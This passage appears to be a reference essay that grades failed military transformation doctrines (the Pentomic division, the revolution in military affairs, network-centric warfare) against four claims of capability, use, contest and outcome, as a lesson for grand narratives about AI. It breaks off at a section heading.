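# Failed Military Transformation Doctrines and Grand Narratives of AI

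## What a transformation doctrine claims and how to grade it

Armed forces have to choose weapons, units and training before they know which war they will fight. Planners usually prepare for several kinds of war. Occasionally they organise around a single idea of future war, most often because a new technology seems to have changed how wars are fought. How does such an idea fare in the war planners expected, or in a different one?

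Western militaries, led by the US, have gone through several of these ideas since the 1970s. The best known are the revolution in military affairs (the claim that information technology and precision weapons were remaking war), network-centric warfare (the theory that a shared information network makes a force much stronger) and hybrid warfare (at first, one opponent's mix of regular weapons, irregular tactics, terrorism and crime). The question matters again because people now tell similar stories about artificial intelligence. *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) already cites a 1950s army reorganisation as a warning against rebuilding the US military around AI.

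*Doctrine* is a military's official account of how it will fight, and it guides training, purchases and organisation. Day to day, it helps people coordinate. A tank commander and an artillery officer who have never met can work together because they learned the same procedures. Most revisions to doctrine are small. A *transformation doctrine* is a rarer kind, based on the belief that one change, usually in technology, will remake war. It leads a military to reorganise its forces around that change.

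A *grand narrative* is broader than a transformation doctrine. It is a single story of how a whole domain will change, in which one cause drives most of the outcome. Every transformation doctrine rests on something like this, but many grand narratives don't involve an army, and the people who tell them may lose little if they are wrong. An army that acts on one has already retrained its sergeants and broken up its regiments by the time it learns of the mistake.

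### The four claims

Arguments about whether a doctrine "worked" tend to go unresolved because the two sides judge different parts of it. One side cites the missile that hit its target, while the other cites the war that dragged on for years. This reference therefore divides every doctrine into four claims and grades each separately. The division was devised for this reference and is not a standard scheme from military studies.

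- *Capability*: what the technology will do. Will the missile hit what its crew aims at? Will the radio carry far enough?
- *Use*: who will adopt the technology, and how well. A working radio is little help to a colonel who has too many people calling on it.
- *Contest*: how the technology fares once others respond. Opponents can copy it, hide from it, or attack something it does not protect.
- *Outcome*: the political or social result. Did the war end sooner, or on better terms?

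These claims need different kinds of evidence. Engineers can settle much of a capability claim on a test range. Testing a use claim takes exercises and some years of ordinary soldiers working with the new equipment. Nobody can fully test a contest claim without an opponent who is trying to win. An outcome claim depends on the other three and on decisions that allies, voters and governments have not yet made.

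The claims also depend on one another, mostly in one direction. A promised victory usually requires the technology to work, the force to use it well and the enemy to find no good answer. If each of these has an independent four-in-five chance, all three come true only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), and success on the battlefield might still not bring the political result. So a doctrine can be right about the technology and still be wrong about the war. *From Revolution to Reality* (Laird, 2026) reaches roughly this verdict on the American theorists of the 1990s, whose technologies did not fail but who underestimated how far their opponents would adapt.

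The possible grades are held, partly held, failed and untested. The last one gets more use than one might expect.

### A worked example: the Pentomic division

The division is the US Army's main fighting formation, and in the early 1950s an infantry division had more than 17,000 soldiers. Since 1939 the Army had organized it into three regiments of three battalions each, so that a commander could put two units forward and keep one back. This structure worked well for massing troops, but massed troops are a good target for an atomic bomb, and by the mid-1950s Army planners expected to face an enemy with atomic bombs.

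The Army also had a financial reason to adapt to nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower's administration relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, which the Air Force would mostly deliver, and cut the Army's budget and manpower. General James Gavin, a paratroop commander who led much of the Army's thinking on atomic war, said years later that the Army had to show it could live with nuclear weapons, "either that or simply go out of business". The remark appears in *The Airborne Mafia*, a history of the paratroop generals' influence on the Army.

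Their answer was the Pentomic division, which replaced regiments and battalions with five "battle groups" of five companies each. Bacevich (1986), in *The Pentomic Era*, reconstructs the reasoning from the journals and speeches of the time. It started from the bomb: find a unit small enough that the division could afford to lose it to one nuclear blast, make sure it can fight alone, and build the division out of those. In attack, nuclear warheads would blow a gap in the enemy's line and troops would drive through it in column. In defence, the battle groups would hold "islands of resistance" three to five miles apart. An enemy who massed to surround an island would make an ideal target for American nuclear fire. (So, unavoidably, would the island.)

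The 101st Airborne Division converted to the pentomic structure in the autumn of 1956, and TIME's *The Pentomic Division* reported that the regiments of all 18 divisions would follow over two years. An infantry division shrank from 17,700 soldiers to about 14,000, according to the Army historical study *Sixty Years of Reorganizing for Combat* (Combat Studies Institute, 1999).

The Army never wrote the new tactics into its main manual, Field Manual 100-5. According to *The Airborne Mafia*, the 1954 edition treated atomic weapons as additional firepower that left tactics unchanged, and the next edition did not appear until 1962. Officers picked up the new ideas from professional journals and generals' speeches. The Army had therefore reorganised around a doctrine it had not formally adopted. *The Rise and Fall of the Pentomic Army* (Williams, 2022) reports that few officers at battle-group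 level or below trained in nuclear tactics.

The capability claim partly held. It was that the Army would have nuclear weapons small enough for a front-line unit, and that new radios, vehicles and aircraft would let scattered units move, talk and get supplies. By 1961 the Army was fielding the Davy Crockett, a 150-pound rocket with a miniature nuclear warhead and a range of a mile and a quarter, but most of the other equipment did not arrive. In the 1957 budget year, missiles and nuclear weapons received more than 43 per cent of the Army's research and development money, while new vehicles got 4.5 per cent and aircraft 4 per cent. The airborne division had 37 helicopters, and other types of division had fewer.

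Tests at the time made the doctrine look better than it was. At Desert Rock VI, a 1955 exercise in Nevada, a tank force sat about 3,000 metres from a 30-kiloton explosion, opened fire within half a minute and was advancing within eight minutes. This impressed the reporters who were there, but Bacevich found a less favourable account in the Army's classified report, which described the exercise as "an unrealistic maneuver". The crews had spent the half-hour before the blast sealed in their vehicles with engines and radios off, unable to see, move or shoot. The force had to turn away 890 metres from ground zero because of radiation inside the tanks. More than 100 wheeled vehicles, which it relied on for resupply, repairs and medical evacuation, took no part.

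The use claim was that ordinary divisions could work this way in both nuclear and conventional war. It failed in peacetime. With the regimental level gone, a division commander dealt directly with as many as 16 subordinate units. A colonel running a battle group had to coordinate five rifle companies, a mortar battery, a tank company, artillery and a reconnaissance platoon over inadequate radios. Commanders took soldiers from combat units to reinforce supply units that were too small to sustain the division. The new division also cost about 35 per cent more per soldier than the old one, by Williams's figure. Australia, Spain, Turkey and West Germany all considered the structure and abandoned it within a few years, according to The National Interest's *How the U.S. Military Planned to Crush Russia*.

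The doctrine failed on contest, though the evidence comes from exercises and Soviet arsenals, not battle. The Army had assumed that only the United States could make small, accurate nuclear weapons in quantity, and that both sides would keep such weapons to the battlefield. By the late 1950s the Soviet Union had its own. Williams writes that wargames showed any battlefield use escalating quickly into a large nuclear exchange. Umpires at one 1955 exercise in Germany estimated two million dead, not counting deaths from radiation. Arthur Collins, later a lieutenant general, recalled a planning problem that used a single 500-kiloton weapon somewhere between Stuttgart and Munich. Collins, who had seen what a bomb of about 20 kilotons did to Hiroshima, asked about the damage and got no adequate reply.

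The outcome claim was that an army built like this could win a limited nuclear war in Europe. The Soviet attack never came, so the claim was never tested. General Paul Freeman said of the structure, "Thank God we never had to go to war with it." Bacevich judges that the reforms had made the Army less effective for the war it did fight, in Vietnam. The Army dropped the structure after John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961, and switched to divisions of three brigades between 1962 and 1964.

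Verdicts like Freeman's call for some caution. The harshest come from recollections that generals recorded years later, when the division's architects had left the service, and Bacevich, a serving officer in 1986, was writing partly to warn the Army of that decade against its own enthusiasm for technology. But some doubts date from when the Pentomic divisions were still in the field. By 1959 officers were arguing in *Army* magazine over whether one force could be ready for both kinds of war.

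### Freedman's survey of predicted wars

One bad reorganisation is weak evidence about ideas of future war in general. *The Future of War* (Freedman, 2017) covers a longer record, about a century and a half of mostly British and American writing on future wars, including strategy, journalism, fiction and, later, political science. Freedman is an emeritus professor of war studies at King's College London.

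Freedman repeatedly found the hope that a strong enough first blow would end a war quickly. When writers explained why an opening attack would succeed this time, after so many had disappointed, they tended to point to a new weapon or tactic. They gave much less thought to what would happen if the enemy kept fighting. Factors such as alliances, economic and demographic strength, and how many casualties a public will bear then increasingly decide the war. Freedman's explanation for the bias is simple and rather convincing. Writers can see roughly what hardware is in development, but the politics depend on choices nobody has made yet. In terms of the four claims, forecasters had their best evidence on capability and their worst on outcome.

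In the Franco-Prussian War, the Prussians and their German allies destroyed a French army at Sedan in September 1870 and captured the emperor. The French still fought on for months, to the surprise of the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck. Schake, in *Book Review Roundtable*, takes the book's central lesson to be that duration matters more than decisiveness, since a side that can absorb the first blow and prolong the war gives non-military factors time to take effect. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, both in 1941, also began with great success but led to disastrous defeat for the attacker.

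In *Iran and the Forever War Trap*, Freedman (2026) has since applied the point, which he calls the "short-war fallacy", to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and the 2026 US-Israeli campaign against Iran. He accepts that quick operations can work, and grants that the American raid on Caracas in January 2026, which seized the Venezuelan president, matched its means to a limited end.

Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh, who scouted Silicon Valley technology for the US Defense Department, disagree with Freedman in the roundtable that Schake introduced. They argue that the failed first strikes he describes came from attackers without superior technology, and that sides with it won decisively. Their best example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the United States beat a very large Iraqi army in days with few casualties. They set aside Korea and Vietnam as wars in which political leaders would not use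 everything they had.

That exception weakens the rule considerably, because political limits on force are a normal part of war. A rule that holds only when leaders ignore those limits describes capability and is of little help in predicting outcomes. Still, the 1991 Gulf War was quick and one-sided, and Freedman's book does not show that technology never delivers.

### When "failed" is the wrong word

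Army Times' *Should the Army bring back the Pentomic Division* (2025) reports a proposal by John Moore, a former British defence official, to revive a version of the structure for battlefields full of drones. Soldiers in Ukraine already survive by scattering, sometimes into groups of four to six, because anything that gathers gets hit. Gavin had much the same worry. Moore thinks that command technology can now handle dispersed units. The article's objection is that small, independent units need experienced leaders, who get killed in long wars. If Moore is right, the lesson is that dispersal was a sound response to a real problem, but the Army adopted it before the equipment to make it work existed. The 1950s grade on use would still stand, because the Army had to command its battle groups with the radios of 1957.

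Other ideas were correct, but an enemy put them to use. In 1912 Arthur Conan Doyle wrote a story in which submarines sink passenger ships. Military History and Heritage Victoria's *The Future of War*, a review of Freedman's book, stresses that British admirals dismissed the story on moral grounds. They accepted that a submarine could sink such ships but did not believe a civilised navy would do it. Germany did it within three years, and Britain suffered for its admirals' mistake.

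Some claims had no clear test. By about 1960, Army colonel William DePuy was arguing that the only sensible purpose of battlefield nuclear weapons was to keep the Soviet Union from winning by using its own. The Soviet Union never used its battlefield nuclear weapons, but that is consistent with three explanations: the American battlefield weapons deterred an attack, the Air Force's bombers deterred it, or Moscow never meant to attack.

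Warnings raise the same difficulty, and Freedman points out that much writing on future war aimed to alarm or persuade rather than to forecast. In George Chesney's story *The Battle of Dorking* (1871), a German-speaking army invades an unprepared England. Chesney, an army officer, wanted the country to take its defences more seriously. The invasion never happened, so the story was wrong as a prediction, but that is little evidence for or against it as a warning.

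## The revolution in military affairs, 1977 to 2001

Soviet officers developed the theory that computers and guided weapons would transform war, and they expected their own side to suffer from it. In the 1970s American engineers worked on Assault Breaker, a project to destroy Soviet tanks far behind the front with rockets that scattered smart bomblets. The Americans built the hardware but wrote little theory about it. Soviet officers saw a richer rival pulling ahead in electronics and wrote at length that war was changing.

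The best known of these officers was Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the Soviet General Staff in 1977. In 1984 he predicted that new non-nuclear weapons would increase the destructive power of conventional forces "by at least an order of magnitude" and bring their effects close to those of weapons of mass destruction. The American analyst Barry Watts quotes the remark in *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, a 2011 review for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank.

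The Soviets called the new way of fighting the *reconnaissance-strike complex*, a system that joined sensors, computers and long-range precision weapons to find and hit targets quickly. For example, an aircraft's radar picks out a tank column moving up behind the front. Computers work out where the column is and assign a missile to it. The missile releases smaller munitions, which steer themselves onto individual vehicles. Most of the gain comes from shortening the time between seeing and shooting, because the column keeps moving while staff officers pass messages.

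Soviet writers concluded from this that whole countries would become the battlefield and that long-range conventional strikes might win a war without nuclear weapons. They thought a defender who waited to be attacked would probably lose, so defence might have to start with a pre-emptive strike. This was another version of the decisive first blow in Freedman's survey, and it again depended on a new weapon.

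Andrew Marshall noticed these writings in the mid to late 1970s. He ran the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that compared American and Soviet military strength. Since the Soviets seemed so worried, the office concluded that it would be useful to worry them more by investing further in the weapons concerned. This could work whether or not the theory was true.

### Krepinevich's assessment

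Marshall also wanted to know whether the Soviets were right. In January 1991, while American aircraft were bombing Iraq, he and Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer on the staff, discussed how they would recognise a new blitzkrieg if they saw one. Krepinevich circulated an answer in the Pentagon in July 1992, and CSBA published it ten years later as *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002).

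Krepinevich defines a revolution in military affairs by four elements: new technology, military systems that apply it, new operational concepts (ideas about how to fight with those systems) and an organisation adapted to them. A military that buys the equipment without changing its concepts and organisation gets little from it. The standard example is the German defeat of France in 1940. Both sides had tanks, aircraft and radios, but the Germans had also worked out how to use them together and had built armoured divisions to do so.

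Krepinevich thought that military capabilities might increase "as much as an order of magnitude or more" over those of forces from the previous 10 to 20 years. He thought the change might take several decades and was probably still in its early stages in 1992, roughly where armoured warfare had been in the early 1920s. He wrote that his suggestions about the particular innovations that might follow "must be very tentative". The paper did not list things to buy, and ended with questions for senior officials about how to find and encourage good ideas, how to buy small numbers of new weapons for experiments, and what part allies should play.

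Krepinevich also expected opponents to respond. Iraq could have taken many simple steps to make American weapons less effective, and future enemies would use decoys, tunnels, jamming and mobile launchers, or acquire nuclear weapons. A revolution would not necessarily favour whoever started it. In the American Civil War, neither side exploited the new weapons well enough to gain a major advantage. Between the world wars, both the United States and Japan developed aircraft carriers, so neither dominated the Pacific as Germany for a time dominated Europe on land.

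All this makes the assessment both careful and hard to refute. Krepinevich's central hypothesis was that "sooner or later" leading powers would exploit the new technologies and make dramatic gains, and no event before about 2010 could have counted strongly against it. The support for it was also weaker than it looked. Marshall convened many panels of experts, and they seemed to agree that the Soviets were right. But he convened them partly in the hope of giving them a shared vocabulary, and people who have just learned to describe a problem in the same words agree more easily.

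The office later replaced "military-technical revolution" with *revolution in military affairs* (RMA) because too many readers thought the revolution was mainly about technology, but the new name did little to correct that impression.

### What the Gulf War showed

A US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 43 days in early 1991, and the main ground campaign took only the last 100 hours. Krepinevich treated the war as a "glimpse" of the revolution, like the battle of Cambrai in 1917, where the British showed what massed tanks might do but did not know how to follow up. Fitzsimonds and van Tol (1994), two naval officers on Marshall's staff, also wondered whether the stealth aircraft and cruise missiles of 1991 were the equivalent of the tanks and aircraft of 1918, with a "1940" still to come. Much of the public took the war as proof that the revolution had already arrived.

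The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked the claims about the air war in *Operation Desert Storm* (GAO, 1997). The war made precision weapons famous, but guided weapons made up only 8 per cent of the munitions by weight. They accounted for about 84 per cent of the munitions' cost. An ordinary bomb cost $649 on average and a laser-guided one more than $30,000.

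The Pentagon had reported that 80 per cent of the bombs dropped by the F-117 stealth aircraft hit their targets. GAO estimated that a planned F-117 strike had a 41 to 60 per cent chance of hitting. Much of the gap arises because GAO counted planned strikes rather than bombs dropped. The aircraft dropped bombs on only about 75 per cent of planned strikes, so an 80 per cent hit rate for bombs becomes 60 per cent for planned strikes. About a third of the reported hits also lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other data, and excluding them lowers the rate to roughly 40 per cent. GAO still called the result highly effective.

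Other claims held up less well. The Pentagon reported a 98 per cent success rate for the Tomahawk cruise missile, but this was the share that launched successfully, and fewer reached their targets. The maker of the most advanced laser-guidance kit advertised "one target, one bomb", but GAO found that at least two of the bombs had been dropped on each of 20 sampled targets, and the average was four. Clouds, smoke, dust and humidity interfered with the sensors that were supposed to work in any weather.

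The more serious shortfall was in finding targets. The coalition hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers for weeks without one confirmed kill, and its planners had identified fewer than 15 per cent of Iraq's nuclear-related sites by the end of the air campaign. More than 70 per cent of the tanks in three divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, survived to the start of the ground war.

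GAO had published its main conclusions in 1996, including a recommendation that the Pentagon reconsider its planned mix of guided and unguided weapons. *GAO Launches a Dud*, in the Air Force Association's magazine, replied that it was "difficult to imagine worse military advice". An association of Air Force supporters could be expected to object, but it had a point. Intelligence officers had assessed the damage to only 357 of the 862 strategic targets in GAO's data, and several types of aircraft had often bombed the same target. These data were enough to show that the advertising was false, but not that guided bombs were no better than unguided ones. GAO's small sample of bridges suggested that pilots needed far fewer guided bombs than unguided ones.

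The armed forces did the opposite of what GAO advised. According to *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), also by Krepinevich, guided weapons rose from 7 per cent of the bombs dropped on Iraq in 1991 to about 30 per cent in the 1999 campaign against Yugoslavia and 70 per cent in the Iraq war of 2003. GAO's assessment of the 1991 weapons was fair, but those weapons were a poor guide to the ones used in 2003.

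### The battle of 73 Easting, refought

The coalition also lost surprisingly few soldiers in 1991, with 240 of its 795,000 troops killed by enemy action. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) calculated that this loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the lopsided war of 1967. Every published forecast had been too high, the best by a factor of three and most by more than ten. This error did more than any theory to persuade people that war had changed.

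Stephen Biddle, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, did not think the popular explanations fitted the facts. At least 600 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing and fought back, more than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944, so air power alone could not explain the result. Better American tanks could not fully explain it either. The Marines, in 1960s tanks without modern armour or thermal sights (which show the heat of a vehicle through darkness and dust), lost fewer tanks than the Army did. And at the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, crews in the latest tanks usually lost mock battles to a practised opposing force with simulated Soviet tanks.

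Biddle's test case was the Battle of 73 Easting, named after a line on the map. On 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm, part of an American cavalry regiment ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard near that line. One troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles, destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles in all, and their fire destroyed one American vehicle and killed one soldier.

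The Iraqis had made bad mistakes. They parked their tanks on the surface behind mounds of loose sand, which could not stop a tank round and stood out as the only features on a flat plain. Their forward observers gave no warning, so many crews mistook the first explosions for another air raid and ran for the shelters.

Researchers had already reconstructed the battle minute by minute in a computer, so Biddle could compare simulated versions in which only one or two factors changed. These factors were two Iraqi mistakes (poor positions and no warning), two American technical advantages (thermal sights and control of the air) and the discipline of the American formation.

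| Iraqi mistakes | American technology | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning (the real case) | Thermal sights and control of the air | 2 |
| Poor positions only | Both | about 2 |
| No warning only | Both | 5 |
| Neither | Both | almost 50 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Control of the air only | 16 |
| Poor positions only | Control of the air only | 39 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Neither | 40 |
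| Poor positions and no warning | Both, but with the formation strung out | more than 25 |

The result in the fourth row upset the advocates most. The Americans keep all their equipment and skill, but the Iraqis correct two mistakes, and the attacking Americans lose more than 70 per cent of their vehicles. This is mostly because a properly dug-in tank sits below ground level and rises to fire only when its crew can see a target. In a sandstorm the Iraqi crews can't see anything at long range, so their tanks stay hidden from the American thermal sights, and the fight starts only when both sides are close.

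In the seventh row, the Iraqis still make every mistake, but the Americans lose 40 vehicles because they have neither technical advantage. New technology was therefore necessary for the result, as were Iraqi mistakes and American skill. Biddle concluded that modern weapons mainly help armies exploit their opponents' errors. They widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies and make much less difference when two skilled armies fight.

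One simulated desert battle is too little evidence for a general theory of war, and the "error-free" case rests on a strong assumption. Iraqi troops in the simulation perform like American ones except where Biddle gives them a specific mistake, so the fourth row shows American-quality soldiers in Iraqi tanks, an enemy the United States has seldom met. Correcting a single mistake helped the Iraqis almost not at all. If most real opponents make several, the technology will often be effective, and Biddle accepted that the United States might again win with very few losses against an army as unskilled as Iraq's. His dispute with the RMA's advocates was partly about what sort of enemy to plan for.

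Biddle answered several lines of criticism in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). Daryl Press argued that either skill or technology alone would have been enough. At the Burqan oil field, poorly equipped Marines beat off an Iraqi attack without loss, and at Wadi al-Batin the Iraqis fought at close range and still could not stop the newest American tanks. Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were defending, which is easier than attacking, and that the Iraqis at Wadi al-Batin shot very badly. More than 70 Iraqi tanks, firing from point-blank range, scored at most about 11 hits. The Iraqis still knocked out four American tanks, so the tanks were not invulnerable.

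Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts proposed a different cause, *situation awareness*, meaning that the coalition's soldiers knew much better where everyone was. This explanation was closer to the RMA than Biddle's because it centred on information. By then, American planners were promising to give their forces almost complete situation awareness.

### From hypothesis to plan

Admiral William Owens became vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior post in the American military, in 1994. In *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems* (1996), he argued that the Pentagon understood its individual programmes well but their combined effect poorly. He wrote that its sensors, command networks and precision weapons were becoming a "system of systems", which would bring a "qualitative jump" in the ability to use force. The aim was *dominant battlespace knowledge*, meaning that American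 commanders would know so much more than the enemy about a theatre of war that they could act first and choose where to strike.

The strategist Edward Luttwak pointed out that Owens had renamed Ogarkov's idea. In Luttwak's account, Ogarkov had plenty of ideas but lacked enough computers to carry them out. The United States had the computers, so the renaming doesn't count against the plan. By then, though, Americans were describing their own strength with a theory that began as Soviet worry about it.

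In the summer of 1996 the Joint Chiefs published *Joint Vision 2010*, a short official account of how American forces would fight in the early twenty-first century. Its four concepts were dominant manoeuvre, precision engagement, full-dimensional protection and focused logistics. Its central promise, according to an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, was that by 2010 the services should be able to stop relying on massed troops and sequential operations, and achieve "massed effects in other ways". General Joseph Ralston, who had succeeded Owens, told reporters that this was "the yardstick by which the services will be measured", according to the military's news service, DVIDS.

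By then, Krepinevich's hypothesis was four years old and had changed considerably as it moved up the hierarchy. Its timescale had shrunk from several decades to fourteen years, and the expected countermeasures received less emphasis than the word "dominant". A suggestion that Krepinevich had called tentative was now a standard for judging budgets.

Planners wrote a *Concept for Future Joint Operations* as the first phase of turning the vision into capabilities. In 1997 the National Defense Panel, which Congress had set up to challenge the Pentagon's thinking, declared that the country "must begin now" to transform its forces, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Air Force announced that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would be able to find and target "anything of consequence" on Earth in near real time. The theory of network-centric warfare, which appeared in 1998, came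 out of the same enthusiasm.

In May 2000 the Joint Chiefs issued a successor, *Joint Vision 2020*, with the goal of "full-spectrum dominance". As DVIDS explained the term, American forces would be able to defeat any adversary and control any situation. Twenty years later Andrew Bacevich, the historian of the Pentomic division, marked the document in The American Conservative's *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020*. Bacevich found one real premise in it, that better information guarantees victory, and almost nothing about history, politics or culture. The photographs showed aircraft carriers, tanks and paratroopers, an assurance to each service that it would keep its traditional job. That is a telling detail, because reorganisation was the element Krepinevich had thought armies most often neglected. (Bacevich was writing as a fierce critic of the wars that followed, and does concede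 that the forces had not finished putting the vision into practice when those wars began.)

### Sceptics and their answers

Watts thought that awareness had won the Gulf War, but in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (1996) he argued that better sensors would not eliminate what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *friction*. The term covers everything that makes real war harder than war on paper, including danger, exhaustion, bad information, chance and the enemy's own will. Friction would persist because people can absorb only so much information under stress and because some of what a commander needs to know does not exist until the enemy decides what to do. One side can still win by suffering less friction than the other, so a force can gain a lot from better information while remaining far from dominant knowledge.

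Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, attacked the same promise on engineering grounds in *Beware the "RMA'nia!"*. Computers were improving very fast, but the sensors that fed them were not, and a fast network is of limited use when its data is poor. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, told the enthusiasts, "We had information dominance in Somalia." During the American operation there in the early 1990s, militiamen in Mogadishu fired about 60 mortars, and American forces spotted and destroyed about two in time.

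In *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare* (2006), Colin Gray, a British-American strategist who had taken part in the debate, accepted that revolutionary changes happen and that the idea is useful. But he argued that every such change prompts a search for tactical, technical or political antidotes, and that the search eventually succeeds. He also argued that a military that becomes superb at one kind of war becomes slow to recognise other kinds.

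Much of this was already in Krepinevich's assessment, which had also forecast countermeasures, so the advocates could accept a fair amount of it. Their strongest reply was that waiting was dangerous. Fitzsimonds and van Tol argued that peacetime armies cannot tell how good they are. Britain and France had also experimented with tanks and aircraft, but few observers in 1939 could have guessed how far behind Germany they were. Warships and bombers last for decades, so many of the main weapons of 2025 would be being designed within a few years. Armies also punish new ideas. Just after the First World War, a superior threatened Dwight Eisenhower with a court-martial for writing about new ways of using tanks.

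O'Hanlon granted most of these points but still thought the advocates bore the burden of proof, because they wanted money for research, experiments and new weapons. With the smaller defence budgets of the 1990s, that money would have to come from troops, training and operations abroad. Biddle agreed about training. He used the battle of 73 Easting to argue that an army could end up worse off if it gave up skill for newer weapons.

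### Kosovo

In 1999, NATO aircraft bombed Serbia to force its troops out of Kosovo. Serbia gave way after more than two months, without a NATO invasion. Guided weapons made up a much larger share of the bombs than in the 1991 Gulf War. Many Americans concluded, as they had after a shorter bombing campaign in Bosnia in 1995, that air power could now achieve the country's aims largely by itself.

Malkasian, in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, notes, however, that substantial local ground forces were also fighting the Serbs in both wars. Their presence did not prove that air power had failed, but it meant that nobody had seen air power succeed alone, a point largely missing from the popular verdict. Serbia was also a small country without allies willing to fight for it. Kosovo is decent evidence that precision bombing had improved since 1991, but little evidence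 of how the new weapons would do against a strong opponent.

### O'Hanlon's forecast, and how it did

Advocates of the revolution in military affairs often reasoned from Moore's law, the rule that the computing power of a chip doubles about every two years, and assumed that other military technologies were starting to improve at a similar pace. Most of the debate stayed general, but O'Hanlon's 2000 book, *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare*, made a forecast that could later be checked. It estimated how much each of 29 kinds of military technology would advance by 2020.

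O'Hanlon sorted 29 technologies into three grades of expected progress. *Moderate* meant improvements of a few per cent, or a few tens of per cent at most. *High* meant doing a battlefield task perhaps 50 to 100 per cent better. *Revolutionary* meant doing important things that had been impossible. Only computer hardware and computer software received the top grade, while eight technologies were graded high and 19 moderate. Physical limits were a large part of the reason for the lower grades. For example, light and radio waves rarely get more than 100 or 200 metres through water, and sonar was already a mature technology, so O'Hanlon had reason to doubt some enthusiasts' expectation that the oceans would become transparent.

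In 2018, O'Hanlon's *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* checked the forecast two years before the period it covered ended. He changed ten of the 29 grades, including all eight "high" ones. Seven of those eight technologies, among them chemical sensors, battlefield radios and nonlethal weapons, had improved only moderately, while progress in robotics had been revolutionary. He raised radar and missiles from moderate to high. The two computer grades and the other 17 moderate grades did not change.

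O'Hanlon judged that the cautious forecast had generally held up. Most things did change slowly, but getting 19 of 29 grades right is less impressive than it sounds. By the revised grades, anyone who had written "moderate" beside every item in 2000 would have got 24 right. That forecaster would have been wrong about computers and robots, which mattered more than the other 26 items combined, but a count of correct grades gives every item equal weight.

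O'Hanlon underrated robotics for two reasons. The first was his method of examining technologies one at a time, which missed the effect of combining them. Robots improved because engineers put small, cheap processors together with better sensors, communications and aircraft. The second was the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which American forces suddenly needed to watch and kill individual people in remote places. Drones could do this without risking a pilot or attracting much political attention, so the forces had strong reasons to innovate quickly, and they did.

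The other miss was the vulnerability that came with the enormous improvement in computers. O'Hanlon had expected the improvement, but the vulnerability was not on the list. Militaries put computers into nearly everything they owned, which gave their enemies new ways to disable it. O'Hanlon thought in 2018 that this might be the most consequential development of the whole period. No work on transistors would have revealed it, because it came from how armed forces chose to use computers and how hackers responded.

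These two misses weaken O'Hanlon's case against the RMA more than their number alone would. Krepinevich had said from the start that revolutions come from combining technologies and reorganising around them, which a list of 29 separate technologies could not test well. O'Hanlon knew this, and had allowed that a few radical advances might in theory be enough to link existing weapons in revolutionary ways. The 2018 view that robots had changed only niche areas of war has become harder to defend since drones spread across the battlefields of Ukraine.

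In 2011 Watts reviewed the 1992 hypothesis that guided munitions, wide-area sensors and computerised command would together change how wars are fought. Watts called the revolution "maturing", which is fair because its parts had developed at different speeds. Guided munitions had developed furthest, and by 2003 the United States normally used them for bombing. O'Hanlon likewise thought that space systems, stealth and precision strike had arrived by 2000 and that later progress was a matter of degree. Neither account describes anything close to complete knowledge of the battlefield.

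### The four claims in 2001

The doctrine's claims about capability had proved partly right. Guided weapons worked, though less well than their makers said, and the United States used far more of them in each successive war. Finding targets remained much harder than hitting them, as the hunt for the Scuds had shown, and no one was close to achieving dominant battlespace knowledge. The only tenfold improvement on record was in the coalition's loss rate in 1991, which Biddle argued would not have happened without Iraqi mistakes.

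Use is also graded as partly held. Pilots and tank crews handled the new equipment very well, which many armies would not have done. But the larger reorganisation had barely begun, and the services had mostly fitted the new weapons into existing units and careers. Krepinevich had allowed decades for the reorganisation, so in 2001 it was late only by the timetable of *Joint Vision 2010*.

No skilled army with modern weapons had yet fought the force that Owens described, so the claim about how it would fare in a contest was untested. Iraq hardly tried to jam American weapons and put up almost no opposition in the air, and Serbia was weak. The Somali militias came closest to an effective counter by firing mortars and then disappearing into a city, but Americans often took the militias' success as a lesson about choosing interventions more carefully.

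The United States achieved some of the promised results. Iraq left Kuwait and Serbia left Kosovo, as the United States had publicly demanded, and very few Americans died. Both aims were limited, however, and Saddam Hussein remained in power. *Joint Vision 2020* made a much bigger promise, to control any situation, which nobody had tried to do.

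## Network-centric warfare in theory and in trials, 1998 to 2003

Owens's "system of systems" assumed that sensors and weapons are worth more together than apart. Two years later, in January 1998, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a technical adviser on the Joint Chiefs' staff, offered an explanation in an article on "network-centric warfare" in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. Armed forces had usually measured their strength in *platforms*, meaning ships, tanks and aircraft that each carry their own sensors and weapons. Cebrowski and Garstka thought that the connections between platforms were becoming more important than the platforms. The Marine colonel T. X. Hammes, in *War Isn't A Rational Business*, a reply in the same magazine, read them as predicting that whoever owned such a network would totally dominate their enemies, who would have no choice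 but to submit.

*Network Centric Warfare* (1999), by Alberts, Garstka and Stein, is a longer and more careful statement of the idea. It defines network-centric warfare as a way of operating that gets more combat power by linking sensors, decision makers and "shooters". David Alberts directed research in the Pentagon office responsible for command and communications. The three say at the start that neither they nor anyone else is an expert, and they call the idea "far more a state of mind than a concrete reality".

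### The causal chain

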